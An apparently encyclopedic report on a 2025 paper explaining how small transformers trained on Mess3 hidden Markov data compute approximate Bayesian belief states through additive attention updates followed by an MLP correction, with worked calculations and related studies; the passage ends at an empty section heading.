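# "Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations" (Piotrowski, Riechers, Filan and Shai, ICML 2025)

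## Hidden states, beliefs and the problem that attention poses

*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* is a 2025 paper by Mateusz Piotrowski, Paul Riechers, Daniel Filan and Adam Shai on the internal workings of transformers, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. Ideal prediction of a sequence works step by step, with each new symbol updating an estimate that already summarizes the earlier ones. A transformer, however, processes all its input symbols in parallel. The paper examines how such a network can still arrive at the step-by-step estimates. It reports that in very small transformers trained on artificial data, the attention layer adds up a separate correction for each symbol seen so far, and the next layer adjusts the total towards the exact estimate.

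The paper combines mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers examine a trained network to find out what its weights compute, with computational mechanics, which grew out of chaos theory and information theory within physics. Computational mechanics studies what a predictor must retain from the past to predict the future as well as possible. The authors used it to calculate in advance what an ideal predictor has to represent, then looked for that representation inside the network. To do this, they needed a data source whose every probability they knew.

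### The Mess3 process

A hidden Markov model (HMM) moves at random between unseen states and emits a visible symbol, or token, at each move. Its next move depends only on its current state. Piotrowski and colleagues used Mess3, a family of HMMs that Sarah Marzen and James Crutchfield introduced in 2017. Each HMM in the family has three states (1, 2 and 3) and three tokens (0, 1 and 2). State 1 favours token 0, state 2 favours token 1, and state 3 favours token 2.

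Two parameters, x and α, determine the rest of the process. The process moves to each of the other two states with probability x, so it stays where it is with probability y = 1 − 2x. It emits the token belonging to the state it has just arrived in with probability α, and each of the other two tokens with probability β = (1 − α)/2. The token reveals the state when α = 1 and carries no information when α = 1/3, because all three tokens are then equally likely in every state.

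A setting that the authors examined closely, x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, will serve as the running example. It makes y = 0.7 and β = 0.2. For each token z there is a matrix T^(z), whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i moves to state j and emits z. For token 0 the entries are:

| | to state 1 | to state 2 | to state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| from state 1 | αy = 0.42 | βx = 0.03 | βx = 0.03 |
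| from state 2 | αx = 0.09 | βy = 0.14 | βx = 0.03 |
| from state 3 | αx = 0.09 | βx = 0.03 | βy = 0.14 |

The matrices for tokens 1 and 2 follow the same pattern, with α in the second and third columns respectively. The three matrices sum to the transition matrix T, which has y on the diagonal and x everywhere else. Since the three states are symmetric, the process spends a third of its time in each. This stationary distribution, π = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), is the best guess of the state before any token appears.

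Mess3 is simple but hard to predict. A 0 is only weak evidence for state 1, the state may have changed since, and no fixed number of recent tokens contains everything relevant to predicting the next one.

### Bayes' update and the fractal

Suppose that an observer knows all these probabilities but sees only the tokens. The observer's belief state is the set of probabilities that the tokens so far support, one for each hidden state, written as a row η. When token z arrives, Bayes' rule turns η into

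η′ = ηT^(z) / (ηT^(z)·**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones. The numerator holds, for each state, the probability that the process has just moved there and emitted z. The denominator is the sum of those three numbers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. It is also the probability that the observer should have given to z beforehand, so the ideal next-token prediction comes out of the same calculation.

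In the running example, a first token 0 takes the belief from π to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The hidden state may change before the next token, which flattens the belief to (0.48, 0.26, 0.26). If the second token is also 0, these numbers are multiplied by 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and dividing by their sum gives (0.735, 0.133, 0.133). If it is 1 instead, the result is (0.316, 0.513, 0.171). In both cases the observer can discard the tokens, because the three probabilities contain all the information in the past about the future.

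Three probabilities that sum to one can be plotted as a point in a triangle, the probability simplex for three states. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents π. Plotting the belief state for every possible token sequence gives a pattern called the belief state geometry, which is a fractal for Mess3.

The pattern is a fractal because the same three rules are applied repeatedly. Each token has a fixed rule that maps every point of the triangle to another point; the rule for token 0 shrinks the triangle, bends it and shifts it towards the corner for state 1. One token gives three possible points, two tokens give nine, and ten give 59,049. Every sequence that ends in 0 leads to a point inside the copy of the pattern produced by the rule for 0, and the same holds for the other two tokens. The whole pattern is therefore made of three distorted copies of itself,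 each made of three smaller ones, and so on. Riechers gave this explanation in Filan's interview *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* (2024). He added that there is no fractal when the current state and the next token together determine the next state, but that one generally appears when they do not, as in Mess3.

### The parts of a one-layer transformer

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. In Piotrowski and colleagues' networks, the embedding is a list of 64 numbers that depends on the token and its position in the sequence. Each later part of the network adds its output to the vector at that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream, and Piotrowski and colleagues also use that paper's way of splitting up attention.

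Attention is the only part of a transformer that carries information from one position to another. At a destination position d, an attention head adds to the residual stream the vector

c(d) = Σ A(d,s) · v(s), summed over all source positions s from 1 to d.

Here v(s) is the OV ("output-value") vector of position s, which is what the head would add from that source before weighting. The head computes it by multiplying the residual stream at s by fixed matrices, so it depends only on the residual stream at s. The weights A(d,s) form the attention pattern. The head computes a "query" vector at d and a "key" vector at each source, takes the inner product of the query with every key, and passes the results through a softmax, which exponentiates them and divides each exponential by the sum of all of them. The weights are therefore never negative, and for each destination they sum to one. A layer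 may have several heads, and their outputs are summed.

After attention, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately and nonlinearly. A final step, the unembedding, converts the result into probabilities for the next token. This report refers throughout to the residual stream at two points: the intermediate activations, after attention but before the MLP, and the final activations, just before the unembedding.

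Piotrowski and colleagues trained a separate network of this kind for each setting of α and x, with one attention head or two, on about 15 million tokens. The training data contained only tokens, so a network could learn about hidden states only by learning to predict the next token.

### The 2024 result

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) had already found that transformers represent belief states, in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained a four-layer transformer with one attention head per layer on Mess3 sequences of ten tokens, with x = 0.05 and α = 0.85. With these values, the hidden state usually stays the same from one token to the next, and each token gives strong evidence about the current state. They then ran every possible sequence through the network, recorded the final activations, and used ordinary linear regression to fit a map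 from the 64 numbers of the residual stream to the three probabilities of the correct belief state. The mapped activations formed the predicted fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

A regression on 64 inputs can find patterns that mean little, but several checks suggest that didn't happen here. The fractal was absent early in training and sharpened gradually as the error fell. A map fitted on a random 20% of the data still reproduced the pattern on the other 80%. The strongest control kept the fractal intact but shuffled which sequence belonged to which point. If the regression could fit any set of activations to any shape, it should have reproduced the fractal here too, but it mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle.

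In Mess3, however, the next-token probabilities almost always determine the belief state, so a network that represented only its next-token prediction would show the same geometry. Shai and colleagues therefore also trained a network on a second process, RRXOR, in which different belief states can share the same next-token prediction. They recovered the belief states from the combined activations of all layers.

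None of this shows how the network arrives at the beliefs. The regression locates them in the residual stream, but Shai and colleagues wrote that they had not tested whether the network contains a circuit for Bayesian updating. Shai had already listed the role of attention's mathematical form as an obvious next step in the April 2024 post, under the same title, that first announced the result. That September he told Filan that "we very much don't have" a version of computational mechanics with the constraints of attention built in. His early observations were that the embeddings of Mess3 tokens formed three points, that the first attention layer spread them into three triangles arranged in a triangle, and that the MLP then stretched these towards the shape of the belief geometry.

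### How the paper came about

Piotrowski began working on the problem as a fellow of MATS, a programme in Berkeley that pairs new AI alignment researchers with mentors. His mentor was Shai, a former neuroscientist who had founded the research organisation Simplex with Riechers, a theoretical physicist. According to the paper's contribution statement, Piotrowski discovered the algorithm that attention carries out and did most of the experiments. Riechers developed the mathematical theory with Piotrowski and Shai, Shai supervised, and Filan managed the project.

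A short version of the paper, *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2024), appeared at a NeurIPS workshop. It reported that the intermediate activations form their own fractal, related to the belief state geometry but distinct from it. The full preprint followed in February 2025, and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) published the final version in July 2025. The final version's abstract describes an extension from single-layer networks to deeper ones.

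### Why attention cannot simply follow Bayes' rule

Bayes' update is recursive, computing the belief after each token from the belief after the previous one. A recurrent network could follow this rule directly because it carries an internal state from one token to the next. A transformer's first attention layer has no earlier belief to update, because the residual stream at each source position holds only the embedding of the token there. According to Simplex (2025), the decisive restriction is that an OV vector can depend only on its own source position.

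Exact updating does not divide up in that way. In the running example, suppose the second token is a 0. If the first token was a 1, the probability of state 2 is 0.48 just before the 0 is taken into account and 0.316 after, a drop of 0.164. If the first token was a 2, the probability falls from 0.26 to 0.171, a drop of 0.089. The same token at the same position therefore requires a different correction depending on what came before it, but its OV vector is the same in both cases.

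The attention weights allow some flexibility because they can depend on the tokens as well as their positions. But a weight can only scale an OV vector, not rotate or reverse it, and the weights at each destination must sum to one.

Changes in the hidden state add to the difficulty caused by the multiplication in Bayes' rule. If the hidden state never changed, the observer could add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, and each token would contribute one fixed term. In Mess3, the state may change between any two tokens, so the observer must mix the probabilities of the three states before each new multiplication. A sum of separate terms then no longer gives the exact answer.

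More layers could ease the problem, because a second attention layer can work on the results of the first. But the 2024 network has only four layers, which allow four rounds of attention for ten tokens. Piotrowski and colleagues focused on the hardest case, a single layer, in which each position receives one round of weighted sums and one pass through an MLP. Their theory starts with the constrained belief, which such a sum can express. It is the stationary distribution plus one independent correction for every token seen.

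## The belief update that a layer of attention can compute

To find the correction for one token, suppose that an observer sees that token and no other. The observer can still work out how likely each hidden state is now. Write S_d for the hidden state after d tokens and Z_s for the token at position s. With no tokens at all, the observer's distribution over the current state is Pr(S_d). Given only that token z_s appeared at position s, it is Pr(S_d | Z_s = z_s), and the correction is the difference between the two. Piotrowski and colleagues define the constrained belief by adding up these differences:

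constrained belief at d = Pr(S_d) + Σ [Pr(S_d | Z_s = z_s) − Pr(S_d)], summed over all positions s from 1 to d.

In Mess3, Pr(S_d) is the stationary distribution π at every position, so each bracket depends only on one token and that token's distance from the current position. A head can therefore produce each bracket as a weight times an OV vector.

The corrections apply to the hidden state, not just to the next token. Piotrowski and colleagues point out that the sum therefore has implications for the whole future of the sequence, as the exact belief does.

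### Calculating the corrections

For Mess3, each correction is computed in two steps. The first step is to compute the effect of the token's evidence at the moment the token appears. If the token is a 0, Bayes' rule changes the belief from π to (α, β, β). Subtracting π leaves a fresh correction of (α − 1/3, β − 1/3, β − 1/3). In the running example, with α = 0.6 and x = 0.15, this is (0.267, −0.133, −0.133). Its entries sum to zero, so adding it to a belief keeps the total at one.

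The second step reduces each token's correction according to its age, because the hidden state may have changed since the token appeared. Call a state's probability minus one third its excess. After each transition, a state's new excess is y times its old excess plus x times the sum of the other two. The three excesses sum to zero, so the other two sum to minus the first, and each transition multiplies every excess by y − x = 1 − 3x. This factor is ζ, an eigenvalue of the transition matrix, and here it equals 0.55. A token n places back therefore contributes its initial correction multiplied by ζⁿ.

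For the sequence "0 1", the equations give:

| | state 1 | state 2 | state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| stationary distribution | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| correction for the 0, one step old | +0.147 | −0.073 | −0.073 |
| correction for the 1, just seen | −0.133 | +0.267 | −0.133 |
| constrained belief | 0.347 | 0.527 | 0.127 |
| exact belief | 0.316 | 0.513 | 0.171 |

These values are calculated from the equations, not measured in a network. Both beliefs put the states in the same order of probability, and their probabilities for state 2 are close. They differ most for state 3, which both tokens are evidence against.

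The paper's main text also gives a more compact formula, which uses token matrices whose rows each sum to one. For Mess3, its result differs slightly from the definition above. After a single 0 in the running example, it gives (0.522, 0.239, 0.239), while Bayes' rule gives (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The compact formula doesn't account for the fact that a 0 also makes it more likely that the process was in state 1 before the move. In Mess3, this only multiplies every correction by the same factor, about 0.71 here, so the predicted pattern is smaller but has the same shape.

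### Why agreement counts for too much

A run of identical tokens shows the main fault of adding corrections independently. The next table gives the calculated probability of state 1 after a run of 0s in the running example:

| Number of 0s | Exact belief | Constrained belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.735 | 0.747 |
| 3 | 0.788 | 0.827 |
| 4 | 0.808 | 0.872 |
| limit of a long run | 0.818 | 0.926 |

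The reason is easier to see when the constrained belief is also written as a step-by-step rule. Each step multiplies every old correction by ζ and adds a new one. The exact belief also flattens by a factor of ζ at each step, because the hidden state may have moved, and then shifts in response to the new token. The two rules differ only in the size and direction of that shift.

Under the exact rule, the shift depends on what the observer already believes. After one 0, the observer thinks state 1 is more likely than the others and so expects another 0 with probability 0.392, up from 0.333. Because the observer updates less on a token it expected more, the second 0 raises the probability of state 1 by 0.255, the third by 0.234, and each 0 late in a long run by 0.218. Under the constrained rule, every 0 raises it by 0.267, which is correct only for the first token the observer sees.

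When the evidence is stronger and the hidden state is more persistent, the sum can stop being a probability distribution. With the 2024 experiment's parameters, α = 0.85 and x = 0.05, state 1 has a probability of 0.85 after a single 0. After a second 0, the constrained update gives state 1 a value of 1.29 and each of the other states about −0.14, while the exact belief in state 1 is 0.975. The three values still sum to one, so the point lies in the plane of the triangle but outside the triangle. This never happens in the running example, however long the sequence.

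The network can work with a value above one because the residual stream holds vectors that need not be probabilities, and the MLP can still move the point before the network makes its prediction.

### The shape that the equation predicts

Plotting the constrained belief for every possible sequence gives a fractal, for the same reason that plotting the exact belief does, but the rule for each token is simpler. A new token shrinks the pattern towards the centre by the factor ζ and shifts it in that token's direction, without bending it. The constrained pattern therefore contains three undistorted smaller copies of itself, whereas the copies inside the exact pattern are distorted.

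For example, when x = 1/6, ζ is one half, and longer and longer sequences fill out the Sierpiński triangle, a fractal made of three half-size copies of itself that touch at their corners. In the running example, the copies are slightly larger than half size, so they overlap a little.

The fresh correction for a 0 is always (α − 1/3) times (1, −½, −½), so α affects only the length of the corrections and whether they reverse direction. They reverse when α is below 1/3, because a 0 is then evidence against state 1. For a given x, changing α only resizes or reverses the constrained pattern, whereas it changes the shape of the exact pattern. An experiment that varies α thus tests whether the attention output follows the additive rule.

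### What the trained networks contain

Piotrowski and colleagues tested the equation on their one-layer networks, whose MLP has a width of 256. They trained the networks with the Adam optimiser, using batches of 128 sequences, a learning rate of 0.0001 and no weight decay. The sequences had no special starting token, so attention at the first position could use only the first real token.

They then ran all 88,572 sequences of up to ten tokens through each network and recorded the residual stream. To plot its 64 numbers, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a cloud of points varies most. The 2024 study had instead fitted a regression to the correct beliefs. PCA doesn't use the beliefs, so it can't create a resemblance to them by fitting, although the authors did in some cases rotate the result slightly to line it up with the theory.

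In the pictures, the final activations matched the exact belief state geometry, while the intermediate activations, before the MLP, formed a different fractal that closely resembled the constrained one. Simplex published the comparison for four settings of Mess3. The match is more informative because the constrained and exact patterns often differ considerably in these settings, so a network that computed the exact belief in its attention layer would have produced a visibly different picture.

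The match was close for α between 0.2 and 0.6. Outside that range, the activations gradually deviated from the prediction, though their overall structure remained similar. Since the predicted shape does not depend on α, this deviation means the attention output changes shape as tokens become more informative. Piotrowski and colleagues judged the fit by comparing predicted and observed patterns side by side, and left the question of how the deviations grow with α to future work. Simplex later wrote that the theory works well for these activations "though not perfectly", and that the team had some leads on the cause.

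One possible explanation for the close fit between α = 0.2 and 0.6 is that this range includes 1/3, the value at which tokens carry no information. Near 1/3, all corrections are small, and the error from adding them independently is even smaller because it shrinks roughly with their square. A network therefore loses little accuracy by adding them. When each token is strong evidence, the sum approximates the exact belief poorly, and the derivation doesn't show that it is the best sum for the MLP to work from, so training might favour a different one. The 2024 experiment used α = 0.85, which is outside the range of close fit.

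The paper also reports how much of the variation in the activations the leading PCA components capture:

| x | α | Intermediate, first two | Intermediate, first three | Final, first two | Final, first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.2 | 87.7% | 96.7% | 98.3% | 99.4% |
| 0.15 | 0.6 | 88.9% | 98.6% | 76.8% | 98.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 85.2% | 91.7% | 85.9% | 96.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 80.3% | 89.1% | 71.0% | 88.6% |

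A belief over three states needs only two dimensions, and two components capture most of the variation in the intermediate activations. But the percentage of variation captured measures how flat the cloud of points is, not how well the equation fits it. At x = 0.15 and α = 0.2, a single component accounts for 96% of the variation in the final activations. A belief pattern that treats the three states alike varies equally in two directions, so much of that variation probably has another source. The activations need more dimensions when x = 0.5, which the authors tentatively link to the alternating sign of old tokens' influence at that setting.

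Networks trained on a different task also begin with an additive step. In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026), each network had two attention layers, but only one was useful. Its attention pattern depended on position alone, so it combined the observed tokens as a weighted sum of their embeddings. That sum was still part of a circuit for computing a posterior probability. Because the task was not Mess3, the result supports the general idea of adding first and correcting later, but not the specific equation.

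### What the MLP has to correct

According to Piotrowski and colleagues, the MLP turns one fractal into the other. The MLP has no access to earlier positions, so all the information it uses must already be in the vector it receives after attention. They describe the MLP's effect as a continuous, nonlinear warp that stretches some regions of the pattern and compresses others while keeping distinct regions apart.

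The run of 0s shows why the warp must be nonlinear. Between the first and second 0, the constrained belief in state 1 rises by 0.147 and the exact belief by 0.135, so the MLP has to shorten this interval by about 8%. Between the second and third, the beliefs rise by 0.081 and 0.054, so it has to shorten the interval by a third. It has to shorten the interval from the third 0 to the limit of a long run by about 70%. A linear map would shorten all three intervals by the same proportion.

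But stretching and compressing may not be enough. In the running example, the calculated constrained belief for the sequence "1 1 1 0" is (0.464, 0.472, 0.064), which makes state 2 slightly more likely than state 1. The exact belief is (0.441, 0.412, 0.147), which makes state 1 more likely. The constrained sum gives too much weight to the three agreeing 1s. For "0 0 0 1", both beliefs are the same except that the probabilities of states 1 and 2 are swapped. The constrained beliefs for the two sequences are therefore close together, on opposite sides of the line where states 1 and 2 are equally likely, and the correction has to move each of them across it. A warp of the plane that treats the two states alike cannot do this without folding the plane.

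The MLP can get around this problem by using the embedding of the latest token as well as the constrained belief. The residual stream still contains that embedding, which differs between the two sequences. It is unknown whether the MLP does this. Piotrowski and colleagues did not derive a formula for the warp, and they left a full account of its mathematical properties to future work. Their theory predicts what enters the MLP and what should come out, but not how the MLP's weights convert one into the other.

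The result is still good enough for accurate prediction. Piotrowski et al. compared networks with different numbers of layers and heads using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the optimal ones. One layer with two heads achieved a low divergence at every setting they tested. For a process as small as Mess3, one round of addition followed by one correction can come close to ideal prediction.

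### Deeper networks

In a deeper transformer, the first MLP doesn't have to do all the correcting, because later layers can work on its output. Piotrowski and colleagues report in the abstract of the ICML version that the first attention layer implements the constrained updates and later layers refine the resulting representations.

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) describes a similar division of work between layers in transformers trained on tasks that include hidden Markov models. The first layer sets up a space of hypotheses, and its attention pattern changes little later in training, while the network's estimates keep getting more precise. Attention in the top layers mattered most for long inputs. Disabling it in the top two layers left the network unable to make stable estimates on sequences longer than those it was trained on. This evidence concerns the order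 in which the work happens and does not test whether the first layer adds up the particular corrections in the constrained belief equation.

Refinement may also stop short of the exact Bayesian belief. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 four-layer transformers on Mess3 with the 2024 settings, for ten million steps each, ten times as long as in the original study. As training went on, the networks' predictions improved, and a linear map recovered the exact beliefs from their final activations with decreasing error. Both trends roughly followed a power law.

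In another network, trained for 100 million steps, the error in the recovered beliefs fell at first, then rose and appeared to level off above its minimum. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that a transformer of finite size cannot express the exact beliefs and may instead settle on a nearby representation that it can express. During training, it could pass closer to the exact beliefs than where it ends up, which would explain the dip. A simple mathematical model of this idea reproduces the shape of the curve but not its measured values. The experiment recorded only the final layer, so it doesn't show how much of the remaining error begins with the sum in the first layer.

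## How the attention weights carry out the update

The constrained belief equation gives the total that attention should produce at each position, but not the attention weights and OV vectors that would produce it. Piotrowski and colleagues derived these by working out how the evidence from a token changes with its distance from the current position, then matching the result term by term with the sum that an attention head computes.

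### How evidence ages

Multiplying a belief by the transition matrix T carries it forward one step, so evidence from n tokens back has been multiplied by Tⁿ. An attention head's OV vector for a given source, however, is the same at every destination, so the head can vary only the attention weight, a single number, with distance. The eigenvalues of T determine whether scaling by a single number can reproduce the effect of Tⁿ.

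An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that stays on the same line when the matrix multiplies it. Its eigenvalue is the factor by which it grows or shrinks, and a negative eigenvalue also reverses it. After n multiplications, the factor is the eigenvalue to the power n. Many other vectors are sums of eigenvectors. The spectral decomposition splits such a vector into eigenvectors, multiplies each by its eigenvalue to the power n, and adds the results.

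Every transition matrix has 1 as an eigenvalue, because the stationary distribution stays the same from step to step: πT = π. In Mess3, the other eigenvectors are the corrections themselves. Each transition multiplies all three entries of a correction by ζ = 1 − 3x, so any vector whose entries sum to zero is an eigenvector with eigenvalue ζ. Such vectors fill a plane, which has two dimensions, so ζ counts twice. Together with the 1, that accounts for all three eigenvalues of a three-by-three matrix, and the powers of T take a simple form:

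Tⁿ = **1**π + ζⁿ(I − **1**π)

Here I is the identity matrix, and every row of **1**π is π. The first term turns any belief into π. The second gives the belief's deviation from π, multiplied by ζⁿ.

In the running example, the correction for a 0 always points directly toward the corner for state 1 and is multiplied by 0.55 at each step, so one number for each distance fully describes how it changes.

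In a less symmetric process, states 1 and 2 might swap with each other with probability 0.4 per step, while each swaps with state 3 with probability only 0.05. The eigenvalues other than 1 are 0.15 and 0.85. Evidence that favours state 1 over state 2 is multiplied by 0.15 at each step and fades almost at once, while evidence against state 3 is multiplied by 0.85 and lasts longer. A correction that first points at state 1 therefore soon points midway between states 1 and 2, and multiplying it by a single number cannot produce that change. The general equation splits each correction into one part for each eigenvalue λ other than 1, and multiplies that part by λⁿ after n steps.

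### Matching the equation to an attention head

The equation describes three probabilities, but the residual stream holds 64 numbers. To connect them, Piotrowski and colleagues assumed that a linear map, f, takes the residual stream to the plane of the probability simplex, with π as the zero point. They also assumed that f turns the intermediate activations into the constrained belief. Everything that follows depends on these assumptions, which they made because the trained networks seemed to fit them.

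Write e(d) for the embedding at position d, and u(z) for the fresh correction that token z produces. The assumptions then amount to

f(e(d)) + Σ A(d,s) · f(v(s)) = Σ ζ^(d−s) · u(z_s), with both sums over s from 1 to d.

This has to hold for every sequence of tokens, so the authors matched the contribution of each source position separately. An earlier token can reach position d only through attention, which gives

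A(d,s) · f(v(s)) = ζ^(d−s) · u(z_s) for s < d.

For the current token, the embedding and the attention head share the work:

f(e(d)) + A(d,d) · f(v(d)) = u(z_d).

The first of these equations determines how attention must fade. The OV vector v(s) doesn't change with the destination, so the weight has to do all the shrinking. Moving the destination m steps further from the source multiplies the weight by ζᵐ:

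A(d+m,s) = ζᵐ · A(d,s) for d > s.

The weight that position 2 gives to position 1 therefore fixes the weight that every later position gives to position 1.

The same equation constrains the OV vectors. After the map f, all OV vectors for the same token must be parallel, since each is a multiple of that token's correction. Their lengths may differ, but only in a particular way:

f(v(s)) = ζ / A(s+1,s) · u(z_s).

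If the next position gives a source little weight, its OV vector has to be long to compensate. The embedding must lie along the same line and supply whatever the head leaves over:

f(e(s)) = (1 − ζ · A(s,s) / A(s+1,s)) · u(z_s).

These formulas leave one weight per source, A(s+1,s), for training to settle. The weights at each destination must still sum to one, and a worked pattern shows how a head can meet both requirements. The table gives a set of weights calculated for ζ = 0.55, not measured in a network:

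| Destination | Weight on position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | | | |
| 2 | 0.550 | 0.450 | | | |
| 3 | 0.303 | 0.248 | 0.450 | | |
| 4 | 0.166 | 0.136 | 0.248 | 0.450 | |
| 5 | 0.092 | 0.075 | 0.136 | 0.248 | 0.450 |

Each row sums to one, apart from rounding. In each column, every weight is 0.55 times the one above.

With these weights, the OV vector at position 1 is the same length as the fresh correction, and the later ones are 2.22 times as long. At destination 5, the token at position 4 contributes 0.248 × 2.22 = 0.55 of its correction, as it should after one step. The token at position 1 contributes 0.092 of its correction, which is 0.55 to the fourth power. The current token contributes 0.45 × 2.22 = 1, a full correction, so its embedding doesn't need to add anything in the plane.

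The token at the first position can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself must be 1. An OV vector of the usual length would then make the update too large. A shorter vector avoids this, but later positions must give it more weight to make up for the shorter length.

### What the trained weights look like

Piotrowski and colleagues checked these relations in a one-head network trained at x = 0.15 and α = 0.6. The OV vectors formed three clusters, one for each token, pointing towards the corners of a triangle. The attention weights decayed exponentially with distance, at close to the predicted rate, and hardly depended on which tokens were in the sequence.

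The attention pattern accounts for the age of the evidence, and the OV vectors hold its content. This fits Elhage and colleagues' earlier observation that where a head moves information from is separable from what it moves. A softmax can easily produce the exponential decay, since lowering the score by about 0.6 for each step back multiplies the weight by 0.55.

Piotrowski et al. traced the process for the sequence "0 1 1 2 0", adding one weighted OV vector per token. After the first 0, the constrained belief calculated from the equation is near the corner for state 1, which has a probability of 0.60. The two 1s move the belief towards state 2, whose probability reaches 0.71. The 2 then makes state 3 the most probable, at 0.46, and the final 0 brings state 1 back to 0.49. By then, the first 0 contributes only 9% of its original correction.

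The finer relations also held. The weight from position 2 to position 1 was much larger than the weights between later neighbours, which were all similar, and the OV vector at position 1 was correspondingly shorter than the rest. The calculated table shows the same pattern, with 0.55 in the first column and 0.248 for later neighbours. This link between a weight and the length of a vector is better evidence for the theory than the decay is, because it follows from the algebra, whereas Piotrowski et al. had already noticed that attention decays roughly as ζⁿ when they made their assumption.

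The embeddings fit the prediction less well. They formed three clusters close to the origin and lay along the same lines as the OV vectors, as predicted, but at the first two positions they pointed opposite to the predicted direction. The authors write that they "do not yet understand the reason".

The formula for the embeddings suggests that their sign is hard to predict reliably, because it depends on a small difference between two larger quantities. At position 1, where A(1,1) = 1, the embedding should point along the token's correction if A(2,1) is above 0.55 and against it if A(2,1) is below 0.55. A modest departure from the theory elsewhere could therefore reverse the predicted sign. That would make the error less damaging, but it doesn't explain why it occurs at these two positions.

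The theory also covers only the plane of the simplex. The intermediate activations vary noticeably in a third direction, and the equations for the attention weights and OV vectors don't explain its function.

### When old evidence changes sign

The decay factor ζ falls as x rises. At x = 1/3, the next state is equally likely to be any of the three, so ζ is zero and only the latest token matters. Above 1/3, each of the other two states is more likely to come next than the current state, and ζ is negative.

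The most extreme case is x = 0.5, where the hidden state has to change at every step and ζ = −0.5. A 0 is evidence that the process is in state 1 now, and therefore that it will be somewhere else one step later. Two steps later it may well have returned. With α = 0.6, a single 0 has the following effect if the observer sees nothing else:

| Steps since the 0 | Multiplier ζⁿ | Probability of state 1 |
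|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.600 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.400 |
| 3 | −0.125 | 0.300 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.350 |

One attention head cannot reproduce this pattern. The OV vector for the 0 points the same way at every destination, so the attention weight would have to change sign, and softmax weights are never negative. Within the theory, a single head could supply at most part of the sum. For example, the embedding could supply the current token's correction, and the head, with its OV vectors reversed, could supply those from one, three and five steps back. The corrections from two and four steps back would be missing.

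Two heads can carry out the update without negative attention weights if their OV vectors point in opposite directions. In the solution that Piotrowski and colleagues derived, one head attends to tokens an even number of steps back and pushes the belief towards the states those tokens indicate. The other attends to tokens an odd number of steps back and pushes the belief away from the states they indicate. Within each head, the weight on a source is multiplied by ζ² for every two steps further back (a quarter when x = 0.5), so it stays positive. Any leftover weight can go to the current position, where the embedding can compensate for it.

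The trained two-head networks used this arrangement. For each token, the two heads' OV vectors lay on opposite sides of the triangle. Piotrowski et al. averaged each head's attention pattern over all sequences, multiplied it by the length of that head's OV vectors and subtracted one result from the other. The difference alternated in sign with distance and shrank at the rate predicted from the powers of ζ.

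At x = 0.5, the final activations of a two-head network closely matched the exact belief state geometry, while those of a one-head network gave an incomplete version of it. When x was above 1/3, the one-head networks' predictions were also further from optimal, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Better predictions alone would be weak support for the theory, because a second head gives a network more ways to fit the data. The opposed OV vectors are stronger evidence, because the negative eigenvalue requires this particular use of a second head.

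*Two (narrow) Heads Are Better than (an Arbitrarily Wide) One* gives another case, on a different task, in which a second head does something that a wider single head cannot. It proves that simplified transformers with one attention layer, one head and no MLP cannot solve a selection task defined on the arrows of a directed graph if the graph contains a cycle, however wide the head is. Extra width would not help a single head in Mess3 either, because a longer OV vector does not make the head's attention weight negative.

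### How many heads a process needs

These results suggest that, in general, the eigenvalues of the hidden process determine how many attention patterns a network needs. Simplex therefore describes attention as a "spectral algorithm", since a spectrum is a set of eigenvalues. For example, in the less symmetric process described earlier, one head could carry the part of each correction that is multiplied by 0.15 at each step, and another the part that is multiplied by 0.85.

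Simplex turned the idea into predictions that it registered before running the experiment. The plan was to train transformers on two independent Mess3 processes at once, with each visible token standing for a pair of tokens, one from each process. The predicted number of heads depends on the two values of ζ:

| ζ of the two processes | Predicted heads | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 1 | both kinds of evidence fade at the same rate |
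| 0.7 and 0.3 | 2 | each rate needs its own attention pattern |
| 0.7 and −0.3 | 3 | the negative value needs two heads of its own |
| 0.7 and −0.7 | 2 | one head serves the first process and the even steps of the second; the other serves the odd steps |

The last row is the most distinctive prediction, because a process with a negative ζ would need fewer extra heads when its decay rate matches its partner's. But Mess3 cannot have a ζ of −0.7, which would require x = 0.567 and make the probability of staying in the same state, 1 − 2x, negative. Its lowest possible ζ is −0.5, so testing the same idea would require a pair such as 0.4 and −0.4.

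Two processes can share a head only if the network can keep the evidence about each separate within one vector. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained four-layer transformers on five processes running in parallel, three of them Mess3, with each token encoding all five outputs. The networks learned to represent the belief about each process in its own set of directions, at right angles to the others. This took about 10 dimensions, whereas a representation of every combination of hidden states would vary in 242. One attention weight could therefore scale the evidence about several processes at once without mixing it. The experiment examined the geometry of the beliefs, not the number of heads that produced them.

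The theory makes less definite predictions about individual heads when the first layer has many of them, and Piotrowski and colleagues note that the detailed correspondence then breaks down. The heads' outputs are added together, and the constrained belief equation fixes only the total. Two heads could split one correction evenly or unevenly, or add parts that cancel out, without changing the intermediate activations. A network with more heads than the eigenvalues require could therefore compute the constrained belief exactly even if none of its heads showed the predicted decay.

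## How far the explanation reaches and what it offers interpretability

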